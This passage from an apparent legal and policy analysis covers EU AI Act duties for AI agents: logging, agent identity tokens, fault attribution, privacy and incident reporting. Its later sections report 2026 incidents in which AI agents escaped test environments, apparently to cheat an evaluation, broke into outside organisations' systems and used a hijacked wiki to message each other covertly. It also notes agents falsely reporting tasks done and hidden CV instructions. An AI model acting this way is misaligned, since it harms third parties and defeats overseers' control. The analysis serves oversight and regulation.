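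A more basic objection is that knowing about an agent does not give people a way to avoid it. An applicant who reads that AI will rank the applications can only accept this or withdraw. The notice helps applicants mainly by telling them that they can ask for an explanation or complain. It cannot replace the testing and oversight that the Act requires of the provider and the employer.

Detailed disclosure can also help attackers. If the software company published exactly how its agent detects hidden instructions in CVs, dishonest applicants could write instructions that it misses. The company can instead publish how often the defence fails and share the method only with its customers' security staff and the authorities. Bontcheva and colleagues take a similar approach to text watermarks, allowing restricted access to the detectors.

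Companies often cite trade secrets as well. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this argument under the GDPR, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. A rejected applicant likewise has little use for the model's parameters. The company could instead explain that the agent recorded three years' experience and that the applicant would probably have been invited with eight, without revealing any secret worth protecting.

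## Traceability: reconstructing what an agent did

If a hiring agent credits an applicant with three years' experience instead of eight, the employer can find out why only if someone kept a record of the step that went wrong. From December 2027, the Act will require some of this traceability for hiring agents and the other high-risk uses in Annex III. The provider of the office assistant has no such duty unless the assistant becomes high-risk.

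### What the Act requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, or let the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

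The Act specifies which events to record only for remote biometric identification. For those systems, Article 12(3) requires at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has only the Act's general purposes for logging to work from. Recording only errors and crashes should not satisfy those purposes, though a provider could argue that it does. The agent that misread the scanned CV produced neither, and a log that omits such a step does little to help identify risks. The draft logging standard may eventually settle some of the detail.

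The words "technically allow" leave another gap. They require a system to be capable of logging but do not expressly forbid an employer from switching logging off. A careful provider would remove the option to do so.

The retention rules cover only logs under a company's own control, and this limit matters more for agents than for most software. The software company may hold the record of the agent's steps, while the employer holds the mail server's log and an outside service holds the record of how it read the CV. If that service deletes its records after a week, neither the software company nor the employer has necessarily breached the rules. The software company can prevent such early deletion by putting a retention period in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

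Six months may also be too short. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, but in France the period is five years. A French employer that deletes everything after six months could lose evidence that it needs to defend itself and that the applicant needs to support the claim. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably requires longer retention in France.

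### One run of the recruitment agent

The following invented log covers one of forty applications. In this version of the product, the main agent starts a second agent to read each CV.

| Time | Agent and model version | On whose authority | Input | Tool call | Result | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Main agent 3.1, model M5 | Recruiter | Job description; ranking rules, version 12 | List applications | 40 files | Recruiter started the run |
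| 09:04:10 | Main agent 3.1, model M5 | Recruiter | Application 23 | Start reading agent | Reading agent starts, with access to application 23 only | None |
| 09:04:12 | Reading agent 1.4, model S2 | Recruiter, through main agent | Scanned CV, 2 pages | Extract text | 1 page of text | None |
| 09:04:15 | Reading agent 1.4, model S2 | Recruiter, through main agent | 1 page of text | Save candidate's details | "Experience: 3 years" | None |
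| 09:09:31 | Main agent 3.1, model M5 | Recruiter | 40 sets of details; ranking rules, version 12 | Save ranking | Application 23 in 17th place | None |
| 09:09:33 | Main agent 3.1, model M5 | Recruiter | Ranking | Request approval | Ranking appears on recruiter's screen | Recruiter approved at 09:41:08 |
| 09:41:10 | Main agent 3.1, model M5 | Recruiter | Application 23; rejection text | Send email | Mail server accepted the message | Covered by approval at 09:41:08 |

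The mistake is in the third row, where two pages went in and one came out. The later steps worked correctly, but on bad data. An investigator who had only the ranking and the email would probably suspect the ranking rules and spend days testing them.

Each field answers a different question.

| Field | Question it answers | What the employer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | In what order did things happen? | Whether the recruiter approved the ranking before the rejection went out |
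| Agent and model version | Which software made the mistake? | Which other candidates the same version may have affected |
| Authority | For whom did the agent act? | Whether the agent exceeded its permissions |
| Input | What information did the agent have? | Whether the agent judged badly or lacked a page |
| Tool call | What did the agent ask for? | Whether the fault lay in the request or in the tool |
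| Result | What did the tool do? | Whether the email actually left |
| Human approval | Who could have stopped it? | Whether anyone exercised oversight |

The software around the model, not the model itself, should write the log, taking each result directly from the tool, because agents sometimes report finishing tasks they have not finished. The provider could add the model's written reasoning as an eighth field, but only as a clue to what happened.

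The approval field needs more detail than a name and a time. In the example, the recruiter approved the ranking after half an hour, but the log does not show whether the recruiter spent that time reading CVs. The software could record which applications the recruiter opened. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the institute's identity specialists, points out that an approval given by reflex is poor evidence that anyone really authorised the action.

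If several companies hold parts of the record, someone must be able to join those parts. The simplest method is to give each run a number and send it with every tool call, so that the mail server and the text-extraction service can store it. Without this number, an investigator has to match entries by time, which fails if the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds and the agent makes several calls a second.

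An employer facing a complaint might also be tempted to edit its log. In their list of open questions, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST, ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable. One established technique is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

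hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the employer later changes "1 page of text" to "2 pages of text", the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who received the latest hash before the change can see that the log no longer matches it. The chain does not show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the program recorded everything.

### How gaps add up

Gaps in a log add up over a long run in the same way as an agent's mistakes. If a logging system records each step fully with probability 0.99, and losses at different steps are independent of one another, the chance of a complete record of 100 steps is

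0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At the 200 actions a day assumed earlier for the recruitment agent, the employer would have a complete record of only about 13% of days. To record 99% of 100-step runs completely, the system would have to record each step with a probability of about 0.9999.

In practice, log entries are rarely lost independently. A storage server that fails for an hour loses every step in that hour. Because this concentrates the losses in fewer runs, more runs stay complete than the formula predicts for the same average loss. But losses can also coincide with the steps that matter most. If a tool crashes halfway through a CV, the crash may stop it from both returning the second page and writing its log entry.

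An investigator doesn't always need the whole record. Seven events led to the rejection of application 23, and the chance that all seven are complete is about 93% under the same assumption. The ranking also depended on the other thirty-nine applications, but an investigator doesn't need them to see that the page is missing. The system should treat a missing entry as an event. If it numbers the entries, an investigator can at least see that number 1,047 is missing, and the software company can make the agent pause before sending an email if the steps that led to it are not recorded.

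### How an agent proves who it is

The authority column is useless if the agent logs in with the recruiter's password, because the mail server then records the recruiter as the sender of every message. NIST says that sharing credentials this way is a common method of giving agents access, and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. It says agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. Running an agent inside an employee's account on a laptop causes the same problem, since the agent has all the employee's permissions and appears under the employee's name.

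With existing standards, an employer could set up the recruitment agent as follows.

1. The employer gives the agent its own identifier and records who is responsible for it.
2. The platform that runs the agent checks which software is running and issues it a credential that expires soon. The agent uses a secret key tied to that credential to prove its identity to other systems. SPIFFE, one of the standards in the concept paper, is a framework for issuing such credentials.
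3. The recruiter logs in and authorises the agent to handle one vacancy. An authorisation server issues an access token, a signed digital pass that can name both the recruiter and the agent. It might let the agent read the applications for that vacancy and send email from the recruitment mailbox for the next thirty minutes. OAuth 2.0, which many websites already use to give one service limited access to another, works in this way.
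4. The agent presents the token with each tool call. The mail server checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, carries out or refuses the request, and logs both names.
5. When the main agent starts the reading agent, it obtains a narrower token for it. This one allows the reading agent to open application 23 and nothing else, for two minutes.
6. To withdraw access, the employer tells the authorisation server to stop issuing tokens and to cancel those already in use. It also disables the agent's identifier in every connected system.

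Delegation should never add permissions, so the main agent's permissions must lie within the recruiter's, and the reading agent's within the main agent's. According to NIST, a specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to help by carrying information about the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who finds one in a configuration file can use it until it expires. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. It recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and points to DPoP, a protocol that requires the sender to prove it holds a matching key.

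Short-lived tokens limit the damage but may not stop an agent in time. At one email every two seconds, the recruitment agent would send all thirty-five rejections in seventy seconds, well before a thirty-minute token expired. The mail server should therefore check with the authorisation server that the token is still valid before each action that nobody can undo. This check slows the agent slightly and makes it depend on another system.

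Tokens that expire very quickly cause a different problem when the work takes a long time. If the recruiter approves the ranking the next morning, the previous day's token will have expired. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes such delayed work among the cases that need robust authorisation, along with agents that act for several users. For example, two recruiters might share one agent when only one of them is allowed to see salary data. The agent would need a separate token for each recruiter, and the provider would have to stop it from using what it learned for one in its work for the other.

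### What identity cannot settle

A valid token shows that the agent was allowed to send the email, but not whether sending it was a good idea or even what the recruiter wanted. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on a November meeting of internet engineers in San Francisco and stresses that knowing which software makes a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. Flanagan adds that people often fail to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If a thousand employers use version 3.1 of the main agent, knowing that version 3.1 sent the email is not enough to identify whose copy sent it.

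Booth and colleagues leave several of the hardest questions open. They ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how an agent can convey the intent behind an action, and how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined. For example, a recruiter might be allowed to see both the interview calendar and the list of staff on sick leave, but an agent that combined them could reveal which candidates the company was considering as replacements for sick employees.

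*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised the filings in a separate NIST consultation on agent security and found that a large group wanted agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and access that can be revoked at machine speed. Many in that group, such as Okta and Cloudflare, sell identity or security services, so their support is unsurprising. Other respondents argued for at least one fixed control outside the model, because attackers can often word prompts to get around a model's refusals. The mail server's check in step 4 is a control of this kind.

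NIST plans to turn this work into a practice guide for companies, with worked examples from its laboratories, but has not yet finished it. In its August post, NIST promised another on principles for durable design, and Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, an online hub and an ongoing invitation for feedback.

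The project will at first cover only agents inside an organisation, where the same employer controls the agent, the mailbox and the authorisation server. It therefore does not help the chair supplier who receives a message from an unknown office assistant. NIST considers consumer agents harder, because a business may be unable to tell an agent from the customer who gave it a password.

### Identifiers and logs for outsiders

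*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make agents traceable outside the company that runs them. Each instance of an AI system, such as one user's session with a chatbot, would have an identifier. Other parties could use it to look up, for example, whether the system has a safety certificate or a history of incidents. The chair supplier could then check the office assistant before agreeing a price, and could identify the exact instance in a complaint.

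In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues compare identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier tells outsiders that an agent is involved. Monitoring can catch a harmful action as it happens, while a log helps to explain it afterwards and so needs to contain more. The paper also considers agents that people run on their own computers, where there is no operating company to keep a log. Providers of computing power or tools could keep some records instead, but this would give a few large companies a detailed view of what everyone's agents do. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn about privacy and the concentration of power.

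A later paper by Chan and others, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds the idea of binding an agent to a person or company that is legally answerable for it. This would be more useful to the supplier than a technical identifier, which does not by itself show who will pay for the chairs.

All these proposals depend on other parties checking the identifiers. A fraudster will run an agent without one. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but that would also shut out honest users, including some who rely on an agent because of a disability. The AI Agent Index showed that adoption was low at the end of 2025.

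### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log of a long run may contain thousands of entries, so companies would like a model to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

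The researchers then tried three methods. In the first, a model read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the log one step at a time and stopped when it found a decisive mistake. The third method was a binary search, in which the model repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

Reading everything at once was the best way to find the responsible agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. The decisive step was best found by reading step by step, but this succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. It makes sense that the step is harder to find, because a system may have only four or five agents but dozens of steps, and an early mistake often looks harmless until later steps build on it.

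Later work improved these results. West, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, had a model infer the hidden cause of a suspicious step, propose a minimal correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On the same data, this raised step accuracy from about 17% to 47% for automatically generated systems and from 12% to 29% for hand-designed ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model for the task. To obtain examples with known answers, its developers inserted faults into successful runs and replayed failed runs with individual steps corrected. On Zhang and colleagues' data, the small model beat much larger general-purpose models of the time by up to 18 percentage points.

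These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But most of the tasks had a known correct answer, so it was clear when a run had failed. There is no such answer for which five of forty applicants are best. If an agent wrongly ranked application 23 seventeenth, a model asked to explain the ranking would first have to recognise that it was a mistake.

At these accuracy levels, the methods can help a software company decide where to look first, but they should not be used to settle a dispute between companies. If one company supplied the main agent and another the reading agent, blaming the wrong company would leave the fault in place, and the next scanned CV would also lose its second page.

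Replaying the run gives stronger evidence. The software company could supply the missing page and repeat the ranking, much as it would to test the effect of three or eight years' experience. It would have to disconnect the mailbox first so the test did not send forty people a second email.

Many faults can be found in the logs without a model. For example, a short program can compare the number of pages before and after extraction in every run and flag any difference. Providers would do well to choose log fields that allow such checks, and to use models only for mistakes that simple rules cannot find.

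### Privacy and deletion

A log detailed enough to explain a rejection contains a lot of personal data. The input column could include entire CVs with home addresses, and perhaps a cover letter that mentions an illness. The log also contains data about the recruiter, which the employer could use to see how quickly they work. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

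Agents make the problem worse because users' instructions to them reveal motives. Flanagan describes someone asking an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and lets them attend a job interview without their employer knowing. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal far less. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records and learn things the user had told none of them.

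Companies can reduce these risks without giving up traceability. In each row, the recruitment agent's log can hold a reference to the CV file, the number of pages and a hash that shows whether anyone has changed the file since, rather than a copy of the CV. However, anyone with access to the hash of a short entry such as "3 years" could guess the entry by calculating the hashes of all plausible values. The program can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the entry before it calculates the hash.

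Access can also be limited. An engineer looking for the missing page needs the page counts but not the candidate's name, and a recruiter's manager usually needs neither. The agent could use a different identifier with each outside company, while the employer keeps the list that connects the identifiers. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who gave it. The chair supplier, for instance, needs to know that the purchasing department will pay, but not which manager typed the instruction.

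As a last safeguard, the employer could delete full inputs once the period for complaints has passed and keep only anonymous error counts. The Act requires it to keep certain logs for at least six months. It can keep these logs for that period even if a candidate asks for erasure sooner, because the GDPR makes an exception for data that the law requires an organisation to keep. The exception does not cover other data the employer might want to keep.

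These measures answer most of the privacy objection, but they can also leave gaps in the evidence. Nobody knows beforehand which detail will explain an unexpected failure, so a provider that records very little may omit it. Once the employer deletes the CV, its hash can confirm that a copy from the candidate is the same file, but the CV cannot be recovered from the hash if the candidate has lost it too. For decisions about people, it is therefore better to record the inputs in full, restrict access to them and delete them on time than not to record them at all. It must also be possible to pause scheduled deletion, so that a complaint in the fifth month prevents the software from deleting the evidence in the sixth.

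## Incident reports and enforcement

A good log also helps a company explain to the authorities what its agent did. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and Article 55 requires the same of makers of models with systemic risk. Article 73 will cover the recruitment agent from December 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and was tested by a series of incidents in 2026, in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems.

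### The two duties to report

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Industry has criticised this definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025).

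The Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 73*). For general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, it sets no fixed deadline and requires providers to report "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines, which *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises.

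| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of the system | The maker of the model |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | As soon as the provider finds a likely causal link, and within 15 days at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
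| What follows | An investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action | Under the Code, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

Suppose an employer's check on 3 March 2028 shows that the recruitment agent has been rejecting women because of career gaps. If this breaches EU equality law, the software company must report it no later than 18 March. The fifteen-day deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that waits nine days before telling the software company may leave it only six days to report. The company can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

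The company must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the agent in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule is hard to follow with agents, because an agent's memory can change every time it works. The company should save a copy of the memory, tools and instructions before the agent handles another application. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

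The hardest part for a provider may be deciding whether there is anything to report. It has about two weeks, while courts can take years to decide whether a pattern of rejections is discriminatory. The Commission had to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September. It invited comments on the draft until November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

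A model maker must keep reporting for longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach as five days. A maker that learns of a breach on 1 March therefore owes a first report by 6 March and updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the matter on 15 May, the final report is due by 14 July. The reports must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, although the AI Office can still ask questions about what a report contains.

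If the office assistant deletes a year of correspondence or emails a confidential contract to a competitor, its provider does not have to report the incident under Article 73, because the assistant is not high-risk. The maker of the underlying model would have to report it only if the model carries systemic risk and the loss counts as serious harm to property.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

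For the first year, nobody could enforce the duties of general-purpose model makers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers to enforce them, which it exercises through the AI Office.

- **Information.** Under Article 91, it can demand documents and answers.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model and test it.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can ask the maker to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
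- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million (15 ÷ 0.03). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for ignoring a formal request for information or giving incomplete or misleading answers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A careless answer can therefore lead to a fine even if the company has done nothing else wrong.

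The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask makers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and incidents. To require specific safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a company directly for breaching Article 55. It can also open a structured dialogue and make the company's promises binding, which may be the quickest way to get better containment.

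Using these powers requires staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The first round of information requests alone went to more than 30 companies. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks sufficient political backing, resources and technical expertise. An open letter in November asked EU leaders for the capacity to check what companies declare about their models, since the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

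### The incidents of 2026

Five incidents or groups of incidents became public between July and September.

| Whose agents, and when | Who was affected | Who disclosed it | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring | A dormant German-language wiki | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Press accounts conflict |
| OpenAI, May | RubyGems, a software registry | Outside researchers on 11 September; OpenAI then confirmed it | None by 18 September |
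| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | OpenAI, in July | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Three organisations | Anthropic | No public confirmation |
| Google, before 18 September | Three companies | Google, on 18 September | No public confirmation |

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI called this misalignment, meaning that its agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. It also said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

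On 7 September, The Next Web reported that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets appear to rely on the same Commission remarks, so one of them may have misunderstood. The Next Web's account is more specific, but the missing date matters as much as the report itself, because a September report about events in the spring would be hard to describe as "without undue delay" if the company had known for weeks.

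RubyGems distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported that the service accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and had to delete over 500 malicious files. The researchers who traced the activity to OpenAI said that its agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

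OpenAI's account, if correct, might explain the missing report, because agents that only read public information would be unlikely to cause a serious incident. But the registry lost four days of new registrations and had to clean up hundreds of files. If the agents caused this, they did real harm, though it is unclear whether it was serious enough to require a report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face break-in, its most serious known incident.

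In that case, OpenAI's models escaped their environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently to cheat on the evaluation. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and to the AI Office. Stan reported that two models took part, including the company's flagship, Sol. OpenAI later said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

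Anthropic's and Google's incidents also happened during tests. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, which it had treated as within the scope of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, which is different from filing an incident report within the Code's deadline.

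These cases show two weaknesses in the reporting duty. First, a company can report only what it notices or is told about, and outside researchers, not the AI Office, exposed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. Second, the company itself first decides how to classify an event. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki case as misalignment. The Code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches but no obvious deadline for strange behaviour that causes no measurable damage. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

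### From questions to possible investigations

After its powers took effect in August, the Commission sent its first formal requests to makers of advanced models, including some with no known incidents. It asked how they protect their models, allow outsiders to test them, and monitor them after release. The tech commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

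In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient. Incomplete answers to the requests could lead to a fine, unlike incomplete voluntary submissions.

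In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission still did not have a full list four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

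On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reports of planned investigations do not mention Google, although its incident resembles Anthropic's.

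### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Anyone investigating these incidents will face the argument that they happened during research, which the Act exempts. Lawyers can base this argument on three provisions.

- **Article 2(6)** exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.
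- **Article 3(63)** defines general-purpose AI models in a way that leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions. On this view, a model is not yet a product if nobody outside the company can buy or use it.

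The exemption also has a good policy reason, which is that a company has to find out what a model can do before it decides whether to release it, and the most useful tests are often the most dangerous. If a failed test could lead to a fine, companies might test less or avoid writing down what they found. Other laws, including those against unauthorised access to computers, would still apply to a test that went wrong.

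The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models cover "the entire lifecycle of the model", from its main training run until the maker retires it. Two provisions give this position some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires makers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its release and use. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission also starts when the maker learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before the model is finished. These provisions would make little sense if the legislators had wanted the AI Office to ignore a model until its release.

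The Commission can also argue that the Act covers some models used only inside the company that made them. If a maker builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the Act treats the model as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that lets such a model write software for its own staff in the EU before release may therefore already have duties for it. But evaluating a model is hardly the same as using it for work, and a company that does everything in California could argue that it put nothing into service in the EU.

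The exemption for scientific research looks weak for these companies, because they develop most of their models to sell them. The exemption in Article 2(8) is much stronger, but it only covers the period before a model goes on the market. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in, Article 2(8) does not protect OpenAI's tests of it. Protection is also doubtful if the model under test is a further-trained version of one already on sale, since the Commission could treat both as one model with one lifecycle.

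The companies' reading is stronger for a model that its maker never releases in any form. The duty to consider risks from "development" can mean that the maker of a released model must account for what happened while it was building that model. Article 2(8) says the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test became one when the agent reached a real company, but in the Act that term refers to deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory, not to accidents. The result is unsatisfactory, since a maker may keep a model unreleased because it is dangerous.

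The Commission may not need to win this point, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market and must assess the risks of those models properly. An escape during testing is evidence of how well a company assesses and contains its models in general. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies also signed the Code of Practice. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies have kept the Code's commitments, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident.

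Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Legislators could close this gap with a narrow amendment requiring makers to report any incident in which a model under development affects an outside organisation. The amendment would not cover ordinary research, and the Commission would not have to prove which model version was on sale on a particular day.

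### The American practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable ones. The practices expressly cover development and evaluation, so they apply whether or not a model is on the market.

The agencies also define an incident differently. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The wiki episode would probably qualify, since the agencies list unauthorised communications as an example. Under the AI Act, it is hard to say what serious harm the posts caused. The agencies also cover near-misses, which neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires companies to report.

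The American definition is narrower in one respect, because it excludes actions that an attacker caused, such as when an agent obeys instructions hidden in a document. If such an attack made a high-risk agent shut down a power plant, the shutdown could be a serious incident under Article 73 but would not be a control incident.

| Stage | American practices | Nearest EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | Risk assessment, testing and cybersecurity under Article 55; risk management for high-risk systems |
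| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | Tracking of incidents under Article 55 and the Code; logs and monitoring for high-risk systems |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence; stopping the activity | Root cause analysis under the Code; investigation and corrective action under Article 73 |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes | Reassessment of risks under the Code; possible measures under Article 93 |
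| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Reports to the AI Office or national authorities |

The American text is more concrete about preparation. It advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, to give them only the access they need, to limit network access to a strict list where possible, and to be able to cut an agent off quickly. Article 55 mentions none of these controls. Its cybersecurity provision requires makers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, but in the 2026 incidents other people's infrastructure needed protection from the model. A maker has to infer a duty to provide that protection from the general duty to reduce systemic risk.

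Outsiders may notice an incident first, so the agencies want companies to set up channels for third-party reports. The Code requires signatories to do the same and to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases. The agencies also want companies to check their monitors, which seems sensible given that outside researchers exposed two of the year's incidents.

Shutting an agent down immediately after an incident limits the damage but may erase the memory needed to explain the incident. The agencies ask companies to stop the activity and keep evidence, while Article 73 restricts changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company can stop the agent and keep the evidence by building a stop control that saves the agent's state before ending the run.

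The EU rules are least detailed on recovery. The agencies want a company to verify and strengthen containment before its agents start work again. Article 55 sets no express condition for resuming a test, so the AI Office would have to ask for one under Article 93 or obtain it as a binding commitment.

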